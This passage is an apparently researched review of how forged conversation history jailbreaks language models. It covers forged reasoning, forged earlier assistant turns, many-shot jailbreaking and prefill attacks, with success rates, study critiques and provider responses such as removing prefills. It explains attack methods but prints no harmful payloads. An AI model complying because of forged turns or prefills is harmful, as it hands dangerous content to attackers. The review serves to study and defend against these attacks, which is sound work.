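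The evidence is weaker that the quantity the probes measure causes the model to comply. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the forged-reasoning experiment on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and found the same overall pattern, but among attacks written in the same style, the probe no longer predicted success. Mogford then pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction, which had little effect on compliance. Pushing them in a direction designed to change compliance also had little effect, so the test was inconclusive. Replacing the activations for the whole forgery with those for the plain version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much.

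Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, agreed that the probes measure a consequence of the internal role signal, not the signal itself. He called the experiment with rewritten forgeries "more fuzzy" because rewriting changes many things at once, and he considers the hidden-command experiment cleaner evidence of causation. So for forged reasoning, the effect of style is well supported, but the internal mechanism is uncertain.

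### Which explanation fits which attack

As an explanation, shallow alignment applies best to prefills. A prefill replaces the opening words of the answer, where refusal training has its strongest effect, and continuation pressure then leads the model to continue from the prefill. A forged reply in an earlier turn leaves the start of the new answer open, so the model can still begin with a refusal. Continuation pressure explains this attack more directly, because the forged reply makes a refusal less likely. Shallow alignment makes the problem worse, because if the rest of the answer largely follows from its first few words, the forged history only has to change those words.

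Neither explanation accounts for all the experimental results. Continuation pressure alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 chose a safe action every time after three harmful ones. Training can evidently teach a model to break a bad pattern, at least when it isn't told to be consistent. Shallow alignment doesn't explain why fake reasoning in a user's message works much better in one style than another.

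Role confusion explains some cases where models act on words they did not write, but it isn't needed to explain why a model accepts a forged assistant message sent through an API. The forged message carries the real assistant marker, so a model that read every marker perfectly would still take it for its own earlier reply. Training a model to rely more on markers could make these forgeries more convincing.

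Role confusion matters more when people use an ordinary chat window. Providers typically neutralise any role markers these users type, but users can still write in the style of the assistant or reasoning role, so neutralising the markers protects less than it seems to.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning before answering could help a model notice that something is wrong with the history, but it is not a reliable defence. The six OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues attacked were all reasoning at maximum effort. A model normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning without checking them again, so text that it mistakes for its own reasoning can escape checking. Rodríguez Salgado switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, so that experiment does not help settle whether reasoning protects a model.

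Alignment can be shallow in reasoning models too. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) compared several safety-trained reasoning models with their base models, as Qi and colleagues had done for ordinary models. In models trained with two earlier methods, STAR-1 and SafeChain, the KL divergence stayed low or fell steadily. The paper interprets this as a drift back towards the unsafe base model as the reasoning gets longer. Its own training method kept the divergence higher, and *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a high, sustained divergence on safety questions for another method. Both papers evaluate their own methods, and a high divergence shows that training changed the model's predictions but not that it made the model safe. Even so, the results suggest that the type of safety training matters more than whether a model reasons.

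In a write-up last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that most of the leading closed models can now resist the forged-reasoning attack. They believe the models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, without getting any better at tracking roles. Ye has also noticed, anecdotally, that models that are better at spotting tampered prefills tend to resist prompt injection better.

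Ye and colleagues consider this distrust a safety problem in itself. If a model does not always act on its own reasoning, people who monitor it by reading that reasoning will learn less about what it will do. A style check is also less useful against someone running an open-weight model, who can let the model write the reasoning and then change only the conclusion.

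## Forged assistant messages in earlier turns

Researchers have reported attack success rates above 80% with forged replies in earlier turns, even though the model can still begin its next answer with a refusal. The figures are hard to compare because the studies assume different kinds of access, allow between one and a hundred attempts, and define success differently. Most also combine forged replies with other techniques, so it is often unclear how much the forgery adds.

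### With access to the API

The simplest version needs only one forged reply. In March 2025, Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft published the Context Compliance Attack. In the forged reply, the assistant briefly discusses a sensitive topic and offers to supply the restricted details. The user's final message just accepts the offer, so a filter that read only that message would find nothing to block.

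Microsoft researchers tried the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, which ranged from a recipe for methamphetamine to a profane rant about inflation. They tried each task five times per model, checked every output by hand, and counted the model as failing a task if any attempt succeeded. Sixteen models failed at least one task, and several, including both sizes of Llama 3.1, failed all 11. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 failed six. The two Llama 2 models, the oldest in the test, resisted every attempt.

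Counting a task as a success for the attacker if any of five tries works can make a model look worse than it is. A model that complied on 20% of tries would have a 67% chance of complying at least once in five. This problem is probably modest here, since most tasks succeeded on the first try. The lack of a comparison with direct requests matters more. Many models might write a fight scene or a rant without any forged history, so the results for those tasks are weak evidence of what the forged reply added.

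Microsoft's blog post about the same experiment covers two more models and lists only ten tasks, and some of its results contradict the paper's. The attack failed to get pipe-bomb instructions from GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini in the paper but succeeded on all three in the blog post. For o3-mini, the results for a phone scam and for ransomware are also swapped. Neither version explains the differences. Nearly every model was vulnerable in both, so the general finding holds, but the result for any particular model and task is not reliable.

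Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a forged history more cleanly in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various demographic groups, with and without two earlier replies in which the assistant had agreed with similar statements. The forged replies raised the average agreement of Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, from 7% to 69%. The question was the same in both conditions, so the history must have caused the change. Still, a model has to do much less to agree with a statement than to write a set of dangerous instructions.

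Forged replies may also work on models that produce images. In *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) attacked a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by putting harmful instructions in a forged reply and following it with a bland request to go ahead. Forged replies from such a model can contain fake images as well as text. Duan and Qian report a significantly higher success rate than established attacks, but they give no rates, only a few sample images showing that the attack can work. The paper's concluding section reads "Work in progress".

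Duan and Qian's explanation is more useful than their data. They argue that safety training teaches a model to be wary of harmful text in user messages but gives it no comparable practice with text in its own messages. If so, moving the same words from a user message to an assistant message should make an attack stronger. Other studies have come closer to testing this prediction.

People other than developers can also get the access these attacks need. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study by Kaya and colleagues of 17 third-party chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history without protecting it against changes, and forging that history made prompt injection attacks three to eight times as successful.

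### With only a text box

Microsoft's blog post says that ChatGPT and Copilot are not susceptible to the Context Compliance Attack because they store the conversation on their own servers. Users can't alter the stored record, but they can still write a new message that imitates the structure of the chat template, and a model may treat part of that message as earlier turns.

Wei and colleagues tested this by changing only the text of a single user message, sent through an API to simulate a chat window. They gave each model a genuine exchange and an imitation one, then asked it to repeat its last reply. The forgery succeeded if the model repeated the reply from the imitation exchange. With the best imitation they found for each model, forgeries succeeded 82–99% of the time across eight models from 2023 and 2024. The test excluded exchanges that a model could not repeat even in its own format,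 so the percentages measure how convincing the imitations were rather than how well the models recalled text.

A model can accept a forged reply as its own without misbehaving. Wei and colleagues added forged turns to three existing attacks: a blunt command to ignore instructions, a popular role-play jailbreak, and a method that disguises the sensitive words in a request. One kind of forged turn showed the assistant agreeing to help, and the other gave examples of it doing so. They counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The table shows the results for two models.

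| Model and existing attack | Alone | With forged agreement | With forged agreement and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ignore instructions | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, role-play | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, disguised words | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Vicuna 7B, ignore instructions | 2% | 66% | 37% |
| Vicuna 7B, role-play | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B, disguised words | 77% | 85% | 94% |

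The forged agreement made a very large difference to the weakest attack on Vicuna but none to the same attack on Llama 3. The study's headline success rates of up to 98% come mostly from the disguised words, which were already effective without forgery. Forged examples sometimes made attacks less successful, perhaps because they showed the model more openly harmful text and prompted a refusal.

A judge that looks for refusal phrases also counts an attack as successful when the chatbot agrees to help but then goes off topic. Wei and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4 classify the answers, which lowered the success rates by less than 6 percentage points on average and by 15 at most. The phrase list therefore overstated the success rates somewhat, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

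The best-known figures for this kind of attack come from *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), in which Meng, Zhang and colleagues got harmful answers to 89% of requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 82% from GPT-4o, using up to ten queries per request. Their first method moves the prefill attack into an earlier turn, where a forged reply begins a harmful answer and the user asks the model to continue. Their second gives the model a preliminary task, so the harmful part comes later in its answer. They had found that a harmful opening became more probable when a paragraph of harmless text came before it, which fits the evidence that refusal training acts mainly on an answer's first words.

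The ten-query figures are partly due to persistence, because the attack rewords the request after each failure. With one query, the second method succeeded on GPT-4o 53% of the time according to one automated judge, Llama Guard 2, and 74% according to its successor, Llama Guard 3. The paper's introduction gives the 82% figure without naming the judge. If every request had a 53% chance on each try, ten tries would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The measured ten-query rate was lower, so some requests evidently kept failing however the attacker reworded them.

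The success of each method depended on the model. As scored by Llama Guard 2, the first succeeded on 91% of single queries to Gemma 2 9B and on none to Llama 3.1 8B, while the second succeeded on 29% and 65%, respectively. All of Microsoft's attempts had failed on Llama 2 7B, but the second method succeeded 47% of the time. A model that is safe against one kind of forged history may therefore be vulnerable to another, which a test with a single attack can easily miss.

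Forged replies were only part of each attack. Meng and colleagues also added a fake system message, invented exchanges in which the assistant promised never to refuse, and a forged bad answer that the user then asked the model to improve. When they removed the fake system message, the first method's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 57% to 1%. On Gemma 2 9B, which has no system role, removing the same text lowered the rate only from 91% to 87%. They never removed all the forged replies at once, so the experiment does not show how much those replies contributed. They queried GPT-4o through its API, so the 82% figure does not show what would happen in ChatGPT's text box.

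More recent evidence on imitation turns concerns AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to hijack agents by planting instructions in material they read. Fake user and assistant messages worked 3.7% of the time, no better than presenting the task as a game or simulation. But Giovanny and colleagues cite an agent benchmark on which forged role markers in a tool's output raised the attack success rate from 5% to 32%. In both cases the attacker was an outsider trying to make the agent act against its user, so neither figure measures how often a user could overcome refusal training this way.

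### Hundreds of invented exchanges

Someone who can forge one exchange can usually forge many. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. They wrote the shots with a model that followed instructions but had not learned to refuse, shuffled them, and sent the whole dialogue as a single query, which required API access.

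Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. On requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, five forged examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful responses was still rising at the longest prompt length, nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful behaviour. Here too, one forged history worked on Llama 2 after another had failed.

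The effect of adding examples followed a regular curve. If n is the number of examples and P is the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer, then on average:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is its lower limit. When K is zero, the relationship is a power law, which appears as a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found a power law in Llama 3.1 8B as well.

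A made-up example shows why the slope matters so much. If C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the probability of the harmful answer is 0.03% after one example, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 1,024 examples to get back to 61%. If training instead halves α, the attacker needs 65,536. Judging by the longest prompts, each example is roughly 270 tokens long. At that length, 1,024 examples take up about 280,000 tokens, which the largest context windows can hold, while 65,536 would take up nearly 18 million.

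Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of ordinary safety training, supervised learning (from example answers) and reinforcement learning (from scored attempts). Both made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither made the model learn more slowly from the examples it was given. Training directly against the attack also failed to stop it once the prompt was long enough. Schaeffer, one of the co-authors, writes that modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

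Wolf and colleagues derived a similar theoretical limit, in which making bad behaviour rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs but does not rule out the attack. The measured curve is weaker evidence than a theorem because nobody can test infinitely long prompts. If K is above zero, the probability of a harmful answer levels off no matter how many examples the attacker adds.

The slope may be hard to change without making the model less useful. Models also learn harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, and Anil and colleagues found that this learning follows power laws too, on tasks such as trivia and logical reasoning. If the same mechanism causes both, a defence that stopped a model from learning bad behaviour from examples could also weaken its ability to pick up a format or a new task. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so the attack worked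 better on them.

The examples did not have to match the final question. When that question was about deception, examples from the discrimination category alone failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the answer to a dangerous question to forge a history that helps extract that answer.

Later open-weight models remained vulnerable, though the results were less consistent. *PANDAS* (2025) tested an improved version of the attack on five of them and got harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B more than 60% of the time with 64 examples. Adding more examples did not always make the attack more successful. The paper suggests that developers may have trained some of these models against attacks with a particular number of examples, which could leave them more vulnerable to attacks with a different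 number.

### What the dialogue form adds

All of these attacks change both what the model reads and who appears to have written it. To separate the two effects, a researcher could present the same words once as a dialogue and once as an ordinary user message. If Duan and Qian are right about safety training, the attack should succeed more often as a dialogue.

The most recent study to try this is *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026). Their program writes a fake dialogue that leads up to a harmful request, sends it to the target in one call, and has another model score the answer from 0 to 5. The program then uses the scores to write better dialogues, with up to 100 attempts per request. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could use.

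The team tested four open-weight models on 50 requests. The search reached a score of at least 4 on every request for three of the models, and on 90% of requests for the fourth, gpt-oss-120b. That model also took more attempts to break, with a success rate of 40% after ten attempts and 74% after 50. Limiting attempts would have given it some protection, but would have done little for the weakest model, which failed on every request within ten attempts.

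They then presented the attacks in three forms: the final request alone, the whole dialogue in a single user message, and the dialogue as separate turns. The results below are averages over the four models.

| Form of the attack | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final request only | 37.5% | 9% |
| Everything in one user message | 73.5% | 29% |
| Dialogue with separate turns | 97.5% | 90% |

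Most of the increase in answers scoring at least 4 came from the added content, and the separate turns had their largest effect on the worst answers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the form of the conversation is responsible for the effect. They argue that a model is less likely to refuse after it appears to have accepted the premise and agreed to help.

However, the comparison favours the dialogue form, because the program made up to 100 attempts to find dialogues that worked as dialogues and none for the other two forms. A fair test would give each form its own search with the same number of attempts. The dialogues also usually begin with a system message, so merging everything into one user message removes that role as well as the assistant's. The search had also reworded the final request, which scored at least 4 on gpt-oss-120b 48% of the time, while the benchmark's original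 requests never did.

Wei and colleagues' older study made a similar comparison without searching over the content. With the same messages, they either imitated real earlier turns or openly asked the model to continue a conversation the user had supplied. Imitation worked better on three of four open-weight models, by 15 to 52 percentage points, and worse on the fourth, by 9 points. When they also disguised the sensitive words, imitation worked better on all four, but by only 8 to 16 points. This is better evidence that apparent authorship matters, although the models date from 2023 and the judge only looked for refusal phrases.

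The many-shot experiments suggest the opposite. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes did not substantially affect the slope of the curve, but they seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered the unfamiliar formats. With enough examples, the pattern seems to matter more than the label. By the end of a long prompt, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels resembled those of the real ones, so the model may have inferred from context which speaker was the assistant.

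Forged messages therefore probably benefit most from appearing to be the assistant's own when the history is short and there is little pattern to continue. Checking assistant messages for forgeries would remove that advantage, but someone could still put the same examples in a user message.

### Newer models and gaps in the evidence

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also report some of the newest results on closed models. They took 40 dialogues that had scored 5 against gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

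| Model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Score of 0 (full refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% | 25 of 40 |

The gap between the companies is too large to be due to chance, even with so small a sample. If the 40 dialogues were a random sample of such attacks, GPT-5's true rate would probably lie between 55% and 82%, and Opus 4.7's between 9% and 32%. The paper credits Anthropic's training for the lower rate, but it tested the models through their public APIs, where outside filters may also have blocked some answers. It gives no results for the same requests without the dialogues, so the table doesn't show how much the forged turns helped the attacks succeed.

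These rates could understate the success of a determined attacker, who would adapt the dialogues to each model instead of sending them once. They could also be too high if the judge scored the attacks too generously. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model the dialogues were designed to defeat, and its scores guided the search. Such a search can exploit a judge's mistakes as well as a target's weaknesses. The team leaves checks by people and by several judges for future work.

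The main studies differ enough in design that their success rates do not belong on one scale.

| Study | Harmful requests | Tries per request | Judge | Release years of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Several sets | One | Refusal classifier; answer probabilities | 2023 |
| Wei and colleagues | At least 100 per test | One | Refusal phrases, checked with GPT-4 | 2023–2024 |
| Microsoft | 11 | Five | People | 2023–2025 |
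| Meng and colleagues | 950 in three sets | One or ten | Llama Guard 2 and 3 | 2023–2024 |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | 50, then 40 replayed attacks | Up to 100, then one | gpt-oss-120b | 2024–2026 |

The study with the most careful judging has the fewest tasks. It has only 11, so a single changed result moves a model's score by 9 percentage points, which is why the contradictions between Microsoft's two tables matter. The studies with hundreds of requests rely on automated judges. These make larger tests practical, but the 21-point disagreement over GPT-4o is as large as many of the differences researchers want to measure.

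For models released later in 2026, the closest evidence is Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, which gives severity scores instead of success rates. A more informative test would send the same harmful requests to a current model with no history, a genuine history and a forged history, and report how often a single attempt succeeds in each case.

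## Writing the first words of the model's answer

In a prefill, the developer writes the opening of the model's current answer, and the model continues from there as if it had generated those words itself. Anthropic calls this "partial-turn prefill" and describes it as more powerful than forging a finished reply, which leaves the model to begin its next answer on its own.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let o be the opening of an answer to a request x. The chance of a harmful answer is an average over all the openings that the model might write:

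P(harmful | x) = Σ P(o | x) × P(harmful | x, o)

A hypothetical model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with an agreement 1% of the time. It goes on to say something harmful 0.5% of the time after a refusal and 80% of the time after an agreement. The overall chance of harm is 1.3%, which is low almost entirely because the model so rarely opens by agreeing. If a user prefills the agreement, the chance rises to 80%. Real models seem to behave somewhat like this one, since refusal training mostly affects an answer's first few words.

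### The FAR.AI study

The most extensive test of prefills comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared five versions of each kind of prefill, for a total of 115 attempts per request on every model.

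Two automated judges scored the results. Both received the request and the text the model wrote, but not the prefill, so an agreeable opening could not raise the score by itself. One judge rated how much the answer would help someone do harm, on a scale up to 5, and the other returned a yes or no. An attempt counted as a success only if the first judge gave at least 4 and the second returned yes.

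With 115 attempts, even a fairly safe model may slip up once. The researchers therefore also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, a comparison that most studies of forged replies lack. They report two success rates:

- **Any strategy** is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts worked. It describes a persistent attacker who tries everything.
- **Best single strategy** allows only one kind of prefill, with five versions per request. The researchers calculate the success rate for each of the 23 kinds and report the highest.

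The baseline follows the same pattern, with the 115 plain attempts divided into 23 groups of five. The table shows results for six large models, with two rows for gpt-oss-120b because its results depended heavily on where the prefill was placed.

| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best single strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
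| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefill in the reasoning | 1% | 1% | 17% | 25% |

(The paper's main text puts the best single strategy above 90% for Qwen3-Next Instruct, but its detailed results give 87%.)

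Prefills made far more difference to models that refuse reliably than to models that answer most harmful requests even without them. The largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct model answered one of the 179 requests in 115 plain attempts, and 173 of them with prefills. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests when asked repeatedly without prefills, and its any-strategy rate with prefills was only 16 percentage points higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, prefills raised the rate from 93% to 98%.

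The most effective kind of prefill succeeded 74% of the time on average across the six models. An attacker who chose the best kind for each model after seeing the results would have succeeded only slightly more often, about 79% of the time on average.

Generic agreement, which doesn't mention the subject of the request, worked on average 19.6% of the time, compared with 47.1% for agreement that named the subject. A likely reason is that a generic opening commits the model to very little, so it can still decline in the next sentence without contradicting itself. A safety test that uses only a generic prefill could therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

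### Size and reasoning

Bigger models were not generally safer. Within most families, the any-strategy rate was about the same at every size, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family it rose from 70% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a rate already close to 100% for small models can't rise much for large ones. The best-single-strategy rate is less limited by this ceiling, but it didn't fall steadily with size either. In the original Qwen3 family, it fell from 82% for the smallest model to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter one, then returned to 82% at 32 billion.

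A reasoning model can be prefilled at the start of its reasoning or at the start of its final answer. Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning for most of the reasoning models they tested. Successful attacks typically produced harmful instructions in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers counted these as successes, which is sensible for open-weight models because whoever runs one can read its reasoning. The same behaviour would be less useful to an attacker on a service that hides the reasoning.

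OpenAI's gpt-oss models were the exception. Prefills in their reasoning worked on only about 25% of requests, even with all 115 attempts. The models usually wrote that the request was not allowed and then refused. Skipping the reasoning and prefilling the final answer raised the success rate to at least 99% for both sizes.

Even without a prefill, skipping the reasoning raised the share of requests that gpt-oss-120b answered from 1% to 30% in 115 attempts. It had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-R1, whose share fell from 83% to 14%. So we can't predict whether reasoning protects a model just from knowing that it reasons before it answers.

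The 25% figure for gpt-oss comes from prefills that the researchers had not adapted to any particular model. When they wrote one to suit how gpt-oss-120b reasons, which they say took little effort, it succeeded 92% of the time. A prefill tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded 55% of the time, or 84% when they also cut the reasoning short. The two models had therefore seemed robust partly because the earlier prefills were not tailored to them.

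The result also depended on the strict scoring rule, which counts only answers that both judges rated harmful. Under that rule, Qwen3-Next Thinking had a best-single-strategy rate of 32%, but either judge alone would have put it at 88% or more. For gpt-oss-120b with a prefill in its reasoning, the any-strategy rate would have been 40% with one judge and 84% with the other. The strict rule is a reasonable way to avoid exaggerating, but the resulting rates are closer to a lower bound than a best estimate.

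Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were correct, which would have required experts in weapons and other sensitive fields. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be right, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That argument is weaker when a prefill skips the reasoning. On a standard set of maths problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96%, but nearly every kind of prefill that skipped its reasoning lowered the score by 10 to 54 points. The tailored prefill, which kept the reasoning, lowered it by only 5. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing with most prefills. Most of the harmful requests also needed general information rather than difficult problem-solving, so a model could lose much of its ability in maths and still answer them.

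### Two smaller tests

A few weeks earlier, *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) had tested a much less determined attacker. It tried three simple prefills on three small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and one automated judge. It counted a request as answered if any of the three prefills worked. The success rates were 22% for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B.

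All three models had refused more than 93% of the same requests without an attack. Qwen3-8B was the least likely to comply when asked directly and the most likely to comply after a prefill, so a model's ordinary refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will respond to a prefill. Gemma 7B, the oldest of the three, often began as the prefill suggested and then broke off to refuse, sometimes producing an answer that made little sense. Some newer defences train models to break off and refuse in this way.

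The two studies report very different compliance rates for Llama 3.1 8B. It complied with under 7% of the Amsterdam requests when asked once, but with 67% of FAR.AI's requests in five plain tries and 93% in 115. The different requests may explain part of the gap, but the number of tries also differed.

The word "sockpuppetting" has caused some confusion. In the revised version of their paper, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis use it only for a hybrid attack in which a program searches for an effective string to put at the start of the answer. Their best version beat a similar search over the user's message by up to 64 percentage points, but the two searches aimed at different target phrases. When both used the same phrase, most of the advantage disappeared on two of the three models.

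The hybrid attack also took far more computing time. Preparing it for the three models took about 119 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The entire experiment with simple prefills took about 7 hours, and the prefills worked as well or better on Llama and Qwen. The paper sensibly concludes that defenders should worry more about simple prefills.

The security company Trend Micro published a test of ordinary prefills, which it called "sockpuppeting", by one of its developers, Kien Do. The company has an interest in the result because it sells a scanner that includes this attack and recommends the scanner in the post. It says it tested 11 models but lists results for only ten. Seven of the ten accepted the prefill, and three rejected the requests outright. Among the seven, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-highest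 rate, at 8.3%.

Do's rates are much lower than FAR.AI's, but they are the share of individual attempts that worked, while the FAR.AI and Amsterdam studies report the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts worked. Gemini's 15.7% comes from 420 attempts with 14 kinds of prefill, or 30 attempts with each kind. If every attempt had an independent 15.7% chance of working, an attacker who tried all 14 kinds on one request would succeed 91% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are harder than others, but it could easily be several times the published rate.

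The test is also hard to interpret because it covers only two goals, writing malicious code and revealing the system message, and has no baseline without a prefill. Most of the successes came from attacks that also forged earlier turns. The results for OpenAI's models, which Do reached through Microsoft's Azure, may not involve true prefills. An interface can accept a final assistant message but treat it as a finished turn, so the model starts a new answer and can open with a refusal. The post doesn't show whether this happened. It is better evidence of which services accepted such requests than of how vulnerable the models were.

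### How providers closed access

OpenAI doesn't offer prefills to developers. In the company's forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an engineer explained that the feature would be very useful for steering a model, but that "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave alignment researchers the same reason in a comment collected in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*. He urged Anthropic to drop prefills too and hoped all the major providers would, because as long as some offered a feature that customers love, the others would feel pressure to follow.

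Anthropic still offered prefills at the time. According to a reply to Sanders written from Anthropic's side, the company kept them partly because it believed its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that run alongside the model, could withstand them. A prefill that gets past the model's refusal training does not automatically get past these filters. The two companies therefore seem to have agreed that the model alone was vulnerable, but they disagreed about whether the filters made up for it.

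Anthropic removed prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its developer notes list the removal as a breaking change. A request that ends with a prefill now returns an error, and Anthropic recommends using system instructions or a setting that enforces an output format instead. The entry gives no reason for the removal. However, Anthropic lists the change among the main safety and alignment findings in the system card, where it calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". This strongly suggests that Anthropic removed the feature because of misuse, though the card doesn't explicitly say so.

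Removing prefills shrinks the set of inputs that a safety guarantee has to cover, but it doesn't make the model any better at handling prefills. In Anthropic's tests, the AI investigator that audits Opus 4.6 can still use prefills, because they sometimes help it find out how the model describes itself. Anthropic tells the judge to disregard most bad behaviour that prefills produce, because customers can't use them. Customers can still forge finished turns, and Anthropic acknowledges that forged histories can induce Opus 4.6 to cooperate with misuse, though less than other models.

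According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a toolkit used to build AI agents, Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefills on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Anthropic's. Agno's software now adds a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant message. This is a harmless fix for a compatibility problem, but it also shows that the two kinds of tampering can differ by a single message. The added message turns a forbidden prefill into an ordinary earlier turn, and the model again writes the start of its own answer.

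Rejecting prefills has some effect on normal use, contrary to Do's claim that it has none. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a developer posting as cormierjohn described the trouble it caused on Databricks, which also hosts Claude. Programs had relied on prefills to control output formats and to resume answers after an interruption. The developer worked around the problem by deleting the prefill before sending each request, which kept the programs running but made some work less well.

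Several hosted services still accepted prefills in early 2026, though whether a service accepted them often depended on the model. The table shows what Do reported.

| Service | Position on prefills |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Accepted up to Claude 4.5; rejected from Claude 4.6 |
| OpenAI's API | Not offered |
| Amazon Bedrock | Rejected for both models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Google Vertex AI | Accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4; rejected for Claude Opus 4.6 |
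| Microsoft Azure | Requests accepted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| Servers that people run themselves | Accepted by default |

Providers can change these settings at any time, so deployers would benefit from testing their own route to a model. The gap for Claude should close as Anthropic retires its older models.

### Why removal cannot protect open weights

A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can reject prefills, as Anthropic does. Common server programs such as Ollama and vLLM don't do this by default, as Do points out, so the company has to add the check itself. The check stops the company's customers from prefilling, but it can't stop people who download the weights, because they run their own servers and can remove any check. A developer also can't remove the ability to prefill from copies that people already have.

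When the person running a model controls both its weights and the opening of its answer, any protection has to be in the weights. Developers can train models to recover from a bad opening, which should at least make simple prefills less reliable. But the person running the model can alter the weights to remove its tendency to refuse. Struppek and colleagues tested publicly available models that other people had altered in this way. They made each of FAR.AI's requests five times, plainly and without a prefill. The altered Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests, the altered Qwen3-Next Instruct to 92%, and the altered gpt-oss-120b to 98%.

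Attackers get better answers from some models by prefilling and from others by using an altered version. The researchers had GPT-5.2 compare successful answers from both methods for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers from the original gpt-oss-120b better 87% of the time. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, which had resisted prefills better than most of the other models, it rated the altered model's answers better 92% of the time. If a model resists prefills, an attacker can therefore download an altered version that doesn't need them.

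## Regenerating, editing and deleting turns, and switching models

Users who cannot prefill or forge answers can still remove answers they dislike by regenerating them, rewording their own messages, or going back to before a refusal. Even a perfect check for forged messages would not flag the resulting history.

### Repeating a request

Suppose a model has a probability p of giving a harmful answer to a certain request, and a user keeps regenerating until one appears. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

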